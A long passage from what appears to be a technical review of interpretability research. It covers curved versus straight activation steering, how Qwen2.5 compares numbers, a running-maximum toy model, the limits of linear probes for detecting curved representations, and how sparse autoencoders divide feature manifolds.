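Researchers often try to change a model's behaviour by steering, which means altering an activation vector while the model runs. The usual method subtracts the average vector for one value from the average for another and adds some fraction of the difference. If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the two averages, the steered vector moves along a straight line as *t* goes from 0 to 1:

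(1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *t* *h*₁

To follow the curve, the experimenter instead changes the value gradually from *v*₀ to *v*₁ and uses the point on the curve for each value in between:

*c*((1 − *t*)*v*₀ + *t* *v*₁)

If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, neighbouring days are 51° apart. The arc from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, each of which is the nearest day for a third of the way. The chord, a straight line from Monday to Thursday, cuts through the inside of the circle, and its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre.

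If a later layer reads the day from the angle, the chord still passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, but each is the nearest day for only 14% of the chord, and the vector there has 22% to 36% of its normal length. Other information in the activation vector can therefore easily obscure these intermediate days. For two months on opposite sides of the year, such as January and July, the chord passes through the centre, which represents no month.

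If the curve folds back near itself, the straight line may also pass close to a distant value, and a model steered along it could jump to that value partway.

Steering along a curve also requires a different vector at each starting point for the same change in value. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies the idea to image generators and adds the vector *c*(*v* + α) − *c*(*v*) to change the value from *v* to *v* + α. If *c* is a straight line, the *v* cancels and the result is the usual fixed steering vector.

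### Steering along the curve in practice

Much of the experimental evidence on curved steering comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in showing that it can control models. Its staff did some or all of the research described below by Wurgaft and colleagues, by Sarfati and colleagues, and on base-ten months. Engels and colleagues, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, worked mainly at MIT.

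Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared the two kinds of steering in Llama 3.1 8B (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They asked the model questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, and averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages and a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities.

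For each pair of answers, they steered the model from one to the other in 50 steps, both along the first curve and in a straight line. At each step, they measured how far the output probabilities were from the second curve, using a distance that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They also checked whether distances between answers in activation space matched distances along the curve of outputs.

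| Answers | Deviation from normal outputs, curved path | Deviation, straight path | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

In the weekday demonstration in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Steering along a straight path often made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and it also led the model to predict words that are not weekdays. On average, the straight path strayed about 2.8 times as far from normal outputs as the curve did.

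The curved and straight paths start and end at nearly the same vectors, so the advantage of following the curve is in the values between them. If the goal is only to replace Monday with Thursday, one straight step is enough.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a smooth sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path they found matched the curve with an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was much weaker for ages, with an *R*² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line. The search was limited to the leading principal components they had used to fit the curve, so it could not have found a path outside them.

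These results concern how the model reads out an answer. Steering at layer 28 changes an answer that the model has mostly worked out already, since Feucht and colleagues found that the same model does addition at layer 18. Wurgaft and colleagues leave steering intermediate quantities to future research.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity the model has to estimate. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. With the spread fixed at 100, the activation vectors for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve.

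Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 raised the mean but made the predictions much more spread out. For comparison, an even mixture of the two end distributions would have a standard deviation of 224. Steering along the curve raised the mean and kept the standard deviation near 100. A second method, which built the path from linear probes for different means, kept the spread steady only between about 300 and 500.

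A wide spread halfway can be part of the model's normal behavior. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the list itself from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to settle. The model's own activations thus leave the curve while it is unclear which distribution the list comes from, even though the curved path is better for changing the mean alone.

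The effects of the mean and the spread are also hard to separate. Sarfati and colleagues tried and failed to predict the vector for each combination of mean and spread by adding a shift along the curve for the mean to a shift along the curve for the spread. An experimenter who wants to change both would need to fit a surface.

An independent reproduction confirmed the main contrast between straight and curved steering. It also found that the probes for intermediate means were much harder to predict from their neighbours than Sarfati and colleagues reported, even with their own code.

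The clearest example of a straight path failing comes from a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position is a single number, but the network's image encoder represents it along a curve that folds back on itself, so positions near the left wall and near the goal on the right have similar vectors. Wurgaft and colleagues report that distances between outputs correlate at 0.99 with distances along this curve, but at only 0.06 with straight-line distances. The "outputs" are probabilities computed from the encoder's own activations, which makes these figures weaker evidence than they appear.

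The predicted images are a better test. When the researchers moved the activation along the curve, the car climbed the hill smoothly. When they moved it in a straight line between the same two endpoints, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* reports that some straight paths cross another part of the curve, and the car then appears at the position that part represents.

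## When does a model compute with a single direction?

Deciding which of two numbers is larger usually takes less precision than adding them. The best straight line through GPT-J's number vectors left a typical error of about 1.6, too large for exact addition. If two such errors are independent and normally distributed, their difference is typically about 2.3. A model that compared numbers by their positions on this line would misorder consecutive numbers about a third of the time, but numbers ten apart only about five times in a million. A line can suffice for many comparisons, even if the same numbers also lie on a curve.

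El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that language models compare values using a single direction. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, they asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two people was born first. Shifting the activation vector at the second name along a direction fitted to birth years changed the answer more often than shifting it along a random direction, but only in about the first half of the layers. For latitudes, the fitted direction worked little better than a random one, though the model they tested could barely answer those questions. They counted any change of answer as a success, whichever way they had shifted the vector, and did not study how the model compares the two values.

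*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* reports a similar difference between layers. In early layers, pushing along a direction fitted to the logarithm of a number affected comparisons about four times as much as pushing along random directions. In later layers, where the numbers' logarithmic spacing is clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. This may be because the later layers already hold the result of the comparison, so changing a number there has little effect on it.

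### How Qwen compares two numbers

In September 2026, Hindupur and colleagues traced the whole process by which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model, compares two numbers. Their prompt gave one worked example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", followed by the same sentence with two new numbers and no answer. Qwen answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

At layer 13, the vectors for the first number lie on a curve. Hindupur and colleagues used distributed alignment search to test whether the comparison depends on a single direction through that curve. This method adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping the vectors' components along it between two prompts changes the answer as intended.

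Suppose one prompt contains 99 and 61, and another contains 12 and 61. In the vector for 12, the experimenter replaces the component along this direction with the one from the vector for 99. Qwen then answers "12", as if 12 were larger than 61. The patch changes the result of the comparison, but Qwen still writes the number in the prompt, not 99. Patching this one direction produced the expected answer in 94% of 400 new examples.

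Hindupur and colleagues propose that the model works as follows:

1. At the first number's position, the model stores the size of that number, *y*₁, as a component along a direction *u*.
2. Attention head 14 of layer 14 copies this component to the second number's position, where it lies along a different direction, *v*₁. The head attends to the first number whatever its value.
3. The second number, *y*₂, already has a component along a third direction, *v*₂. The residual stream adds the two, giving *f*₁(*y*₁)*v*₁ + *f*₂(*y*₂)*v*₂, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ rise with the numbers.
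4. Neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges.
5. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local comparisons and write the result along one direction, as a yes-or-no signal.

The direction changes in the second step, which keeps the two numbers separate, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps the length of the next word separate from the number of characters remaining. The directions *v*₁ and *v*₂ are nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.08), so the sum places each pair of numbers at its own point in a plane. The pairs whose first number is larger lie on one side of a straight line in that plane.

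Qwen separates the two sides in two stages, although a linear readout could do it in one. Each of its feed-forward neurons multiplies two values, one of which is close to zero over part of the plane, so the neuron responds only in the remaining region. Some of the important neurons in layer 14 compare the two numbers within such a region, while others only indicate that the numbers fall there. In layer 15, several neurons respond positively whenever the second number is larger and negatively whenever it is smaller. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 important neurons among the 37,888 in the two layers. Holding those 12 at their original values made patching the plane much less effective.

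The next table shows how often each patch made the model's answer begin with the expected digit. The columns separate prompts that differed in their first number from those that differed in their second.

| What the researchers patched | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| *u*, at the first number | 94% | not tested |
| *v*₁, in the output of head 14 | 46% | 0% |
| *v*₁, in the residual stream after that head | 71% | not tested |
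| *v*₂ | 0% | 79% |
| *v*₁ and *v*₂ as separate patches | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| The plane containing *v*₁ and *v*₂ | 81% | 94.8% |
| The whole activation vector after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| The answer direction in layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

Two of the 3,584 dimensions therefore have nearly the same effect as the whole vector at that point. Patching *v*₁ works better in the residual stream than in the output of head 14, which suggests that other parts of the model also write the first number along *v*₁. The researchers fitted the answer direction only on prompts that differed in the first number, which may explain why it works worse in the other case.

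Replacing a whole vector can also disturb more than the comparison. In one example, the researchers replaced the vector for 52 with the vector for 89 in a prompt that also contained 71. The expected answer was 52, but Qwen wrote 59, combining the first digit of 52 with the second digit of 89. Whole-vector patches at the second number in layer 13 gave the right first digit 98% of the time but the right number only 11.5%. Patching *v*₂ alone gave the right number 78.5% of the time, so this direction affects the comparison without replacing the number's last digit.

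One result does not fit the proposed algorithm as well. Changing the layer-13 vector at the first number only along *u* produced the expected digit 94% of the time, but replacing the whole vector, which includes the same change along *u*, did so only 7% of the time. Something else in the vector must counteract that change.

### What the prompts leave open

The two numbers in each patching test were at least ten apart and had different first digits, so comparing the tens digits alone would have given the right answer every time. Qwen can also tell that 43 is larger than 42, but these tests do not show whether it uses the same direction to do so. Close comparisons might be hardest for large numbers. Hindupur and colleagues summarise the rise along *u* with a logarithm, and on a logarithmic scale the step from 98 to 99 is about a ninth as long as the step from 10 to 11.

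Distributed alignment search can also find directions that work only on the examples used to fit them. One direction fitted to 16 examples worked on all of them but on only 69% of new ones. Hindupur and colleagues therefore used 128 examples. A second fit of *u* from a different starting point then gave almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. For three-digit numbers, the two fits had a cosine of only 0.82 and success rates of 86% and 80%.

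The patches show that changing these directions is enough to change the answer, but Qwen may not need them, since it might compute the same answer another way without them. The neurons and the attention head make the account more convincing than the fitted directions alone would, but it covers only one operation in one model, tested with nearly the same wording every time.

### Adding a third number

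Given three numbers, Qwen appears to compute, at the second and third, whether the current number is the largest so far. For 60, 85 and 40, the result is yes at 85 and no at 40. The largest number in any list is the last one to get a yes, or the first number if no later number does.

At the third number's position, heads 14 and 18 of layer 14 bring in the first two numbers. The model now represents the three numbers along three directions. Feed-forward neurons again make local comparisons, and the result appears along one direction in layer 15. A "no" at this position does not indicate which earlier number was larger, so the model also needs the result from the second number's position.

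At the end of the prompt, a head in layer 20 attends to the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues have not worked out how the head finds that number, but suggest the model may search backwards for the most recent yes. The evidence is weaker than for two numbers. Some patches rarely changed the final answer, so the researchers instead measured how far each patch moved the scores of the competing answers.

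### The cheapest code for a running maximum

In November, Hindupur and colleagues published a second study, of the small running-maximum model mentioned earlier. The model reads 100 random numbers from 1 to 1,000 and, after each one, outputs the largest so far. It has a table that gives each number a 128-dimensional vector, a single attention step, and a second table of output vectors. The attention score between two numbers is the dot product of their vectors divided by √128. After training, the model's output was correct at 99.97% of positions.

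*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined a similar task with 64 numbers and 32 dimensions, where a single direction representing a number's size dominated the attention scores. The newer study gives a mathematical reason to expect such a direction.

As described earlier, each number's vector must have a larger dot product with the vector of any larger number than with itself. Any angle between two vectors reduces their dot product, so the larger number's vector must be even longer to compensate. For given margins between neighbours, the vectors are therefore shortest when they all lie on one ray from the origin.

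Even this arrangement can require long vectors. For the larger of two numbers to get 90% of the attention, its attention score must be 2.2 higher, which means its dot product must be about 25 higher. If each number on a ray has exactly this lead over the previous one, the vectors' lengths grow roughly with the square root of the number and reach about 220 at 1,000.

A ray also can't identify the retrieved number here, because the model's decoder has no separate constant for each output. The model therefore needs a component off the ray as well.

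Hindupur and colleagues prove that the input and output tables must differ if attention goes entirely to the highest score. If the tables were the same, each number would have a single vector, *E*_q for the current number *q* and *E*_m for a larger number *m*. For *q* to attend to *m*, *E*_q·*E*_m must exceed *E*_q·*E*_q. But when *q* is itself the maximum, the output step would require *E*_q·*E*_q to exceed *E*_q·*E*_m, which contradicts the first condition.

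The most efficient line depends on how the model compares items. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) considers a model that takes the dot product of each item with one fixed vector and compares the results. Because those results can be negative, the most efficient arrangement is an evenly spaced line centred on the origin, and the vectors don't need to keep getting longer.

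Singh also trained small transformers on a hidden order of 10 to 20 items, showing them only comparisons between neighbours. As the models learned to order distant pairs, their item vectors moved towards a line in the right order. With further training, both the line and the ability deteriorated. This suggests that the models used the line to compare items, but Singh did not test this by patching it.

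### Order and identity in one vector

Hindupur and colleagues split each number's vector into a component along a direction *p*, for order, and the remainder, for identity:

*E*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*p* + *r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is perpendicular to *p*. For a current number *q*, the largest number *m* and a smaller rival *k*, the difference between the two dot products that determine attention is

*a*_q(*a*_m − *a*_k) + *r*_q·(*r*_m − *r*_k)

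The first term compares the numbers by their positions along *p*, and the second is interference from the identity components. If the first term is positive and larger than the absolute value of the second, the interference can't reverse the comparison. For example, with *a*_q = 10, *a*_m = 12 and *a*_k = 11, the first term is 10, so the comparison holds for any interference between −10 and 10. A similar condition keeps the order component from disrupting the output.

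All four training runs produced this split, though the conditions above only make it possible and don't guarantee that training will produce it. The first principal component held about 70% of the variance among the number vectors, and position along it rose almost perfectly with the number. This component alone accounted for nearly all the variation in the dot products used for comparison. The remaining components traced a curve and supplied most of the match between each number and its output vector. The condition for safe comparison held for about 99% of combinations of current number, maximum and rival.

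To test the two parts, Hindupur and colleagues patched the second number in a sequence with parts of the vector for a larger number. Suppose the sequence begins 1, 300, 120, 450, and the patch comes from the vector for 700. If the order component carries only order, patching it should make the model rank 300 as high as 700, so the model would continue to output 300 after 450 appears. If the remainder carries only identity, patching it should make the model output 700 at first and then switch to 450 as usual.

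Both effects appeared, but the first was incomplete. Patching the order component transferred order at 40% of the relevant positions and identity at under 1%. Patching the remainder transferred identity at 92% and order at under 3%. Replacing the whole vector transferred both almost perfectly.

The 40% partly reflects a difficult test, because the larger number was only five above the largest competing number in the tested stretch of the sequence. The patched number usually got the highest attention score, but often by too little to determine the output. In another test, the patched number mainly had to exceed the previous maximum, and patching the order component worked in 87% of cases. Patches along the second principal component or random directions transferred neither order nor identity. Those patches were also much smaller, so this control doesn't fully separate the effect of direction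 from that of patch size.

### Where identity gets in the way

The separation is least reliable for close numbers. Hindupur and colleagues tested all 499,500 pairs of different numbers in both orders. The model was right 99.97% of the time when the larger number came second and 98.8% of the time when it came first. Accuracy fell to 56% for neighbouring numbers with the larger first.

The order matters because the model attends from the second number. If the second number is smaller, the earlier number has to get the higher attention score. But the second number's identity component matches itself much better than it matches the earlier number's, which shifts attention toward the smaller number. In 99% of the errors, the model output the smaller number.

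Large numbers are easier to compare because the order term is multiplied by *a*_q, which grows with the current number. When the larger of two neighbouring numbers came first, accuracy was 36% for maxima below 334 and 85% for maxima of 667 or more.

The model also answers correctly on many pairs that the theory predicts it should miss. When neighbouring numbers were in the harder order, the larger one got the higher attention score only 3% of the time, yet the model answered 56% correctly. The output step can apparently recover the larger number from a mixture in which the smaller one has more weight. The theorems do not cover this case because they assume that attention retrieves one number at a time.

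### When a line is enough

Needing to identify numbers does not by itself explain why the identity components form a curve. A straight line that misses the origin can also identify them, as described earlier. When Hindupur and colleagues trained a version whose decoder could have identified numbers on a ray, it still learned the same split and the same kind of curve. (It had less training data and more passes through it, so the comparison is not exact.)

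For numbers below about 800, the similarity between two identity components depends mostly on how far apart the numbers are. This kind of symmetry produces harmonics in word embeddings. But the inputs here are independent random draws, so no number occurs more often with its neighbours than with other numbers, and the source of the symmetry remains unexplained.

The dominant order direction is easier to explain because it appears to depend on the dot products in the attention step. When Hindupur and colleagues replaced these with distances, the first principal component accounted for only 2.7% of the variance and no longer followed the order of the numbers. The modified model still reached 96.3% accuracy, but they did not analyse how.

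Hindupur and colleagues contrast treating a curve as a crystal, whose shape an experimenter must preserve when changing a value, with treating it as clay, which an operation can flatten onto a line if it needs only the order of the values. The running-maximum model supports the clay view for operations that compare values, since the order patches worked without keeping the vectors on their original curve. This is compatible with the steering results in the previous section, where moving along the straight path between two values disrupted the outputs along the way.

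The same distinction may explain why Qwen and Claude 3.5 Haiku compare numbers differently. Qwen only has to pick out the larger number, and it can use any direction along which the numbers keep their order. Haiku's boundary heads have to detect a particular difference between two counts, which they do by rotating a curve. Producing an exact answer can take many more dimensions. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used 22 dimensions to control Gemma4-12B's answers to addition and subtraction problems.

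The running-maximum model is the clearest case so far of a model using the same set of vectors as a line for one operation and as a curve for another. The Qwen study shows only the use as a line, because it did not test another operation on the same numbers.

Even when models compare two quantities, they don't always use positions on one shared line. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, two rough cues, which quantity had the larger numeral and which had the larger unit, explained 76% of the variation in one model's preferences. The lengths in metres explained only about 3%.

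Changing the parts of the activation vectors that matched the differences in numeral and unit also steered the answers better than changing those that matched the converted lengths. Sasaki and colleagues gave each difference 512 dimensions in this experiment, so either difference could lie along a line or a curve.

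## How can an experimenter tell a line from a curve?

Researchers usually look for a scalar quantity by fitting a linear probe. The probe can predict the quantity almost as accurately when the values lie on a curve as when they lie on a line, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that the network stores the quantity along one direction.

Suppose that a network places the counts from 1 to 150 evenly around half a circle. The angle θ runs from −90° to 90°, and the vector for each count is (cos θ, sin θ). The cosine is the same for θ and −θ, so it doesn't help a linear probe, and the best probe predicts the count from the sine alone. Its *R*² is the squared covariance of θ and sin θ divided by the product of their variances:

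*R*² = (2/π)² / (π²/12 × 1/2) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

Gurnee and colleagues measured almost the same *R*², 0.985, for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count, although the model represents that count along a curve in six dimensions. The match is a coincidence, since Haiku's curve is not a half circle. A high *R*² can also make a probe look more precise than it is, because it measures errors relative to the spread of the whole range. The counts from 1 to 150 have a standard deviation of 43, so an *R*² of 0.986 means a typical error of about 5 characters.

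Other measures separate the shapes much better. The next table compares five arrangements of evenly spaced values without noise. The helix has a radius of 1 and rises by 1 with each turn.

| Arrangement of the values | *R*² of the best linear probe | Variance in the first principal component | Distance between the ends, divided by the length of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
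| Half circle | 0.986 | 84% | 0.64 |
| Three quarters of a circle | 0.90 | 67% | 0.30 |
| Full circle | 0.61 | 50% | 0 |
| Two turns of a helix | 1.00 | 45% | 0.16 |

The probe fits the helix perfectly because one of the helix's three coordinates is the value itself. Even an *R*² of 1 therefore doesn't rule out a curve.

A probe's direction can also be misleading. In the running-maximum model, Hindupur and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, and it predicted numbers left out of the fit with an *R*² of 0.981. But its direction was about 78° away (a cosine of 0.216) from the order direction, which the model uses to compare numbers. Subtracting the average vector for the smaller half of the numbers from the average for the larger half is a much cruder method, but it gives almost the same direction as the order direction.

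Regression can miss the direction along which the activations vary most, because it weights a coordinate by how much that coordinate improves the fit, even if the activations barely vary along it.

### How harmonics add up to a straight line

Karkada and colleagues explain why linear probes work so well on curves made of harmonics. Let a value *x* run from −π to π around a loop. Its Fourier series is

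*x* = 2(sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − …)

If the network stores the harmonics as coordinates, a linear probe can approximate *x* with a weighted sum of them. Harmonic *n* accounts for 6/(π²*n*²) of the variance in *x*, so the best probe has an *R*² of 0.61 with one harmonic, 0.83 with the first three and 0.94 with the first ten. Adding harmonics therefore makes *x* easier to read with a linear function, even though it also makes the curve bend more.

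The series also shows how a probe's direction can go wrong. Suppose that the amplitude of harmonic *n* is proportional to 1/*n*. The probe then has to give every sine the same weight, and with 20 harmonics its cosine with the direction of the first sine is 1/√20, or 0.22. (The number vectors in the running-maximum model don't form a loop, so this only illustrates how such a low cosine can arise.)

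Karkada and colleagues prove a general version for evenly spaced values whose slower harmonics have larger amplitudes. The squared error of a probe that can use the first *r* principal components falls in proportion to *r*^(−1/*D*), where *D* is 1 for a quantity such as the time of year and 2 for a position on a map. Halving the squared error therefore takes twice as many components for the time of year and four times as many for a position.

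They found the predicted rate for years in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. They also found the usual overfitting when a probe had too many components. Once the number of components reached the number of training years, the error on those years quickly vanished, while the error on new years rose to a sharp peak. In that range, a probe's accuracy on its training examples therefore can't be used as evidence.

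The loop is hard to fit with a linear probe because the value jumps from π back to −π. A quantity with two ends is easier to fit because it has no such jump. For the exponential statistics described earlier, with *s* = 0.5, a linear probe on the curve's first coordinate alone gives an *R*² of 0.92, and a probe on the first three gives 0.98.

This result changes how we should read *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), an influential probing study. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places and events through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then used ridge regression to predict the latitude and longitude or the date from the activation vector at the last token of each name. Accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off about halfway through the model, and larger models did better. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones, which Gurnee and Tegmark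 took as evidence that the representations are linear.

The representations of place and time are linear in the sense that a linear function can read them. But a nonlinear probe would also add little to a linear one if the representation were a surface that ripples through many dimensions, because the linear probe could already combine the ripples into nearly straight coordinates. The 50 to 100 principal components that the study used are only a weak hint of such ripples, because the components of whole activation vectors also carry a great deal besides place and time.

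A later post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, applied the same method to landmarks but trained the probes to predict three coordinates on a globe instead of latitude and longitude, and it found a globe. A flat map separates places that are close together on the globe but lie on opposite sides of a line in the Pacific. If probes can recover both a flat map and a globe from the same activations, neither probe's accuracy shows which one the model uses.

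### Tests that can separate the two

A simple improvement is to average the activation vectors for each value and apply PCA to the averages. If the averages lie on a straight line, one component holds all the variance, however unevenly they are spaced. On the half circle, the second component holds 16% of the variance, so the curve is easy to see even though the probe misses only 1.4% of the variance in the count.

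The averages can bend for reasons unrelated to the quantity. For example, a count of 140 occurs only in documents with wide lines, so its average also includes anything else the model stores about such documents. Haiku represents line width mainly at the newline tokens, which limits this problem for its character count. More generally, an experimenter can compute the averages separately for each line width and check that the curves agree.

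A smooth arch in a PCA plot is also weak evidence about how the model uses the curve. Karkada and colleagues predict that whenever the similarity of two values depends only on the distance between them, any two principal components will trace a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose horizontal and vertical positions each follow a sine wave. They found these curves in the word embeddings of calendar years, which come from an algorithm that does no arithmetic with the years.

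Ringing in the similarity matrix, where cosine similarity falls and then rises again, rules out a straight line. As a point moves away from its starting position along a line, the angle between its vector and the starting vector can only grow, so the cosine never rises. A set of probes can therefore reveal a curve that a single regression probe misses. Ringing appears among the 150 separate probes for Haiku's counts, and six principal components captured 82% of the variance among those probe vectors.

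Without ringing, cosines can fail to distinguish a line from a curve. Scaling every vector on a line that misses the origin to length one turns the line into an arc of a circle but leaves the cosines unchanged, so the line and the arc have identical similarity matrices. Distances do distinguish them, because the distance from 10 to 140 on a straight line equals the sum of the steps in between, while the distance between the ends of a half circle is only 64% of the path. Noise in the averages lengthens every small step and can make a line look curved, so it is safer to measure steps of about ten counts.

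None of these tests shows which part of the shape the model uses. To find out, experimenters can patch a single direction, patch the whole subspace and compare the results. The choice of values matters because a layer that uses only one coordinate and a layer that uses the angle can give similar answers. On the half circle, replacing the sine coordinate of the vector for 75 with the one for 150 gives a point close to (1, 1). A later layer that uses only the sine would treat this point as 150, but one that uses the angle would treat its 45° angle as 113. Patching 42 with the sine coordinate of 120 would be a poor test, because a layer that uses the angle would get 114, which is close to 120.

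The patching experiment on Haiku is incomplete by this standard, because Gurnee and colleagues did not report a patch along a single direction. The rotation in the boundary heads is better evidence that the model needs more than one direction.

If a patch along one direction fails, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong direction. In the running-maximum model, it would have been easy to make this mistake by patching along the ridge probe's direction. If the patch succeeds, the conclusion holds only for the operation tested. The running-maximum model, for example, compares numbers along one direction but identifies them using the rest of the vector.

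### How a sparse autoencoder covers a curve

All of these tests require the experimenter to know which quantity to look for. An SAE can be trained without that knowledge, but each feature in its dictionary is a single direction, and in most designs a feature's coefficient can't be negative. The SAE therefore usually covers a curve with a family of features, each active over one stretch and overlapping with the next, like the ten features for Haiku's character count.

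An early example comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. None of its known curve-detecting neurons responded to curves at certain orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on five early layers and tested the detectors on artificial images of curves at many orientations and radii. Some dictionary items closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations.

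The SAE also split a neuron that responded to curves at two very different orientations, mainly into two items for single curves and one for the double curve. The double-curve item weakened as Gorton raised the penalty on active items, which suggests that it was an error of the SAE. Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't claim to have tested systematically how common they are.

Calling the new detectors "missing" makes sense if each detector is a separate feature. But if orientation is a single quantity represented on a closed curve, the new detectors sample that curve more finely than the neurons already did.

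The difference matters because a list of features leaves out how they fit together. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the research organisation Apollo Research, argues that a list of seven features labelled with the days of the week doesn't show that their vectors lie on a circle in order. Similarly, labels such as "35 to 55 characters" show when each count feature is active, but not that a single rotation can shift the whole count. Labels can even hide that two features belong together. In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one feature labelled as cold weather and another as extreme heat cover opposite ends of a temperature curve.

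### Do larger dictionaries waste items on curves?

Four items at right angles are enough to reconstruct every point on a circle, with at most two active at a time. Training may still add more, because a common SAE penalty is proportional to the sum of the active coefficients, and each added item lowers that sum a little. For points at distance 1 from the centre, exact reconstruction from the two nearest items requires coefficients that sum to 1.27 on average with four items, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24.

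Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling as the dictionary grew, until it had dozens of items. They worried that a large SAE might keep adding items to a few common curves instead of finding rarer features.

To study this, they treat training as a problem of dividing *N* items among the features. If feature *i* is present on a fraction *p*ᵢ of inputs and receives *n*ᵢ items, the total loss is

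Σ *p*ᵢ *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), with Σ *n*ᵢ = *N*

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on inputs that contain feature *i*. They assume that the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−(1+α)) and that the loss on each feature falls as *n*^(−β). A large β means that the first few items do most of the work.

If β is larger than α, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)), and a growing share of the items goes to common features. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features.

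A single common curve can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature was a curve whose loss fell slowly as it was given more items, and all the others were on/off features that needed one item each. With 100 million items, the dictionary found only 3 million features, because the curve took about 97 million items.

Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on α and β, which nobody knows. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for points on spheres in six to eight dimensions. They also guessed α from the rate at which language models improve with size, getting values from 0.07 to 0.34. Those numbers would put SAEs in the bad regime, but in guessing α they assumed that the features an SAE should find are the same units that determine this improvement.

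The same study provides the strongest evidence against the worry. All the points on those spheres had the same length, whereas a real feature varies in intensity. When the length varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two items per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis.

The threshold that keeps an item narrow may explain this. An item that should respond only within 10° of its own direction needs a threshold of 0.985 for vectors of length 1. With that threshold, it responds to no vector of length 0.5, but to every vector of length 2 within about 60°. An item that covers a short stretch of the curve at one intensity therefore covers none of it, or far too much of it, at another.

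If many items crowded onto one curve, their directions would be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues looked for such near-duplicates in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found few. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 items with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one dictionary they examined more closely, those neighbours were never active. An SAE for InceptionV1 had more near-duplicates, which could be copies of the same item. The researchers leave open whether SAEs waste items in practice and don't know how ripples would affect the answer.

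This problem did not appear with Haiku's character count, which is a real curve with ripples. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that the count features covered very similar ranges in each, with the ranges widening in a similar way at higher counts. They suspect that the start of the line of text, where the count is near zero, fixes the position of the first feature, which then fixes the positions of the rest.

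The larger dictionaries did split some features in another way. Three features covered counts from about 20 to 45, but one was active at every line width, another mainly in documents with long lines, and the third mainly when the line was almost full. The extra features represent combinations of the count with something else, so they aren't wasted, as features that only divided the same curve more finely would be.

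Haiku has ten features for a curve in six dimensions, which is close to the two items per dimension in the toy experiments. The similarity is only numerical, because each of Haiku's features responds to its own range of counts rather than to one side of an axis.

### Shattering, capture and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ask how an SAE divides a curve among its items. They built artificial data from 48 known shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each data point was a sum of points from a few of these shapes, placed in 128 dimensions. They then trained SAEs with 512 items, exactly *k* of which were active at once, and varied *k*.

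At low *k*, different items covered different parts of the same shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. Near *k* = 4, a small fixed group of items worked as a set of axes for the whole shape, which they call compact capture. At higher *k*, many redundant items were active at each point and no small group accounted for the shape, which they call dilution. The best value of *k* presumably depends on how many shapes each data point contains and how many dimensions they have, so 4 may not be best for other data.

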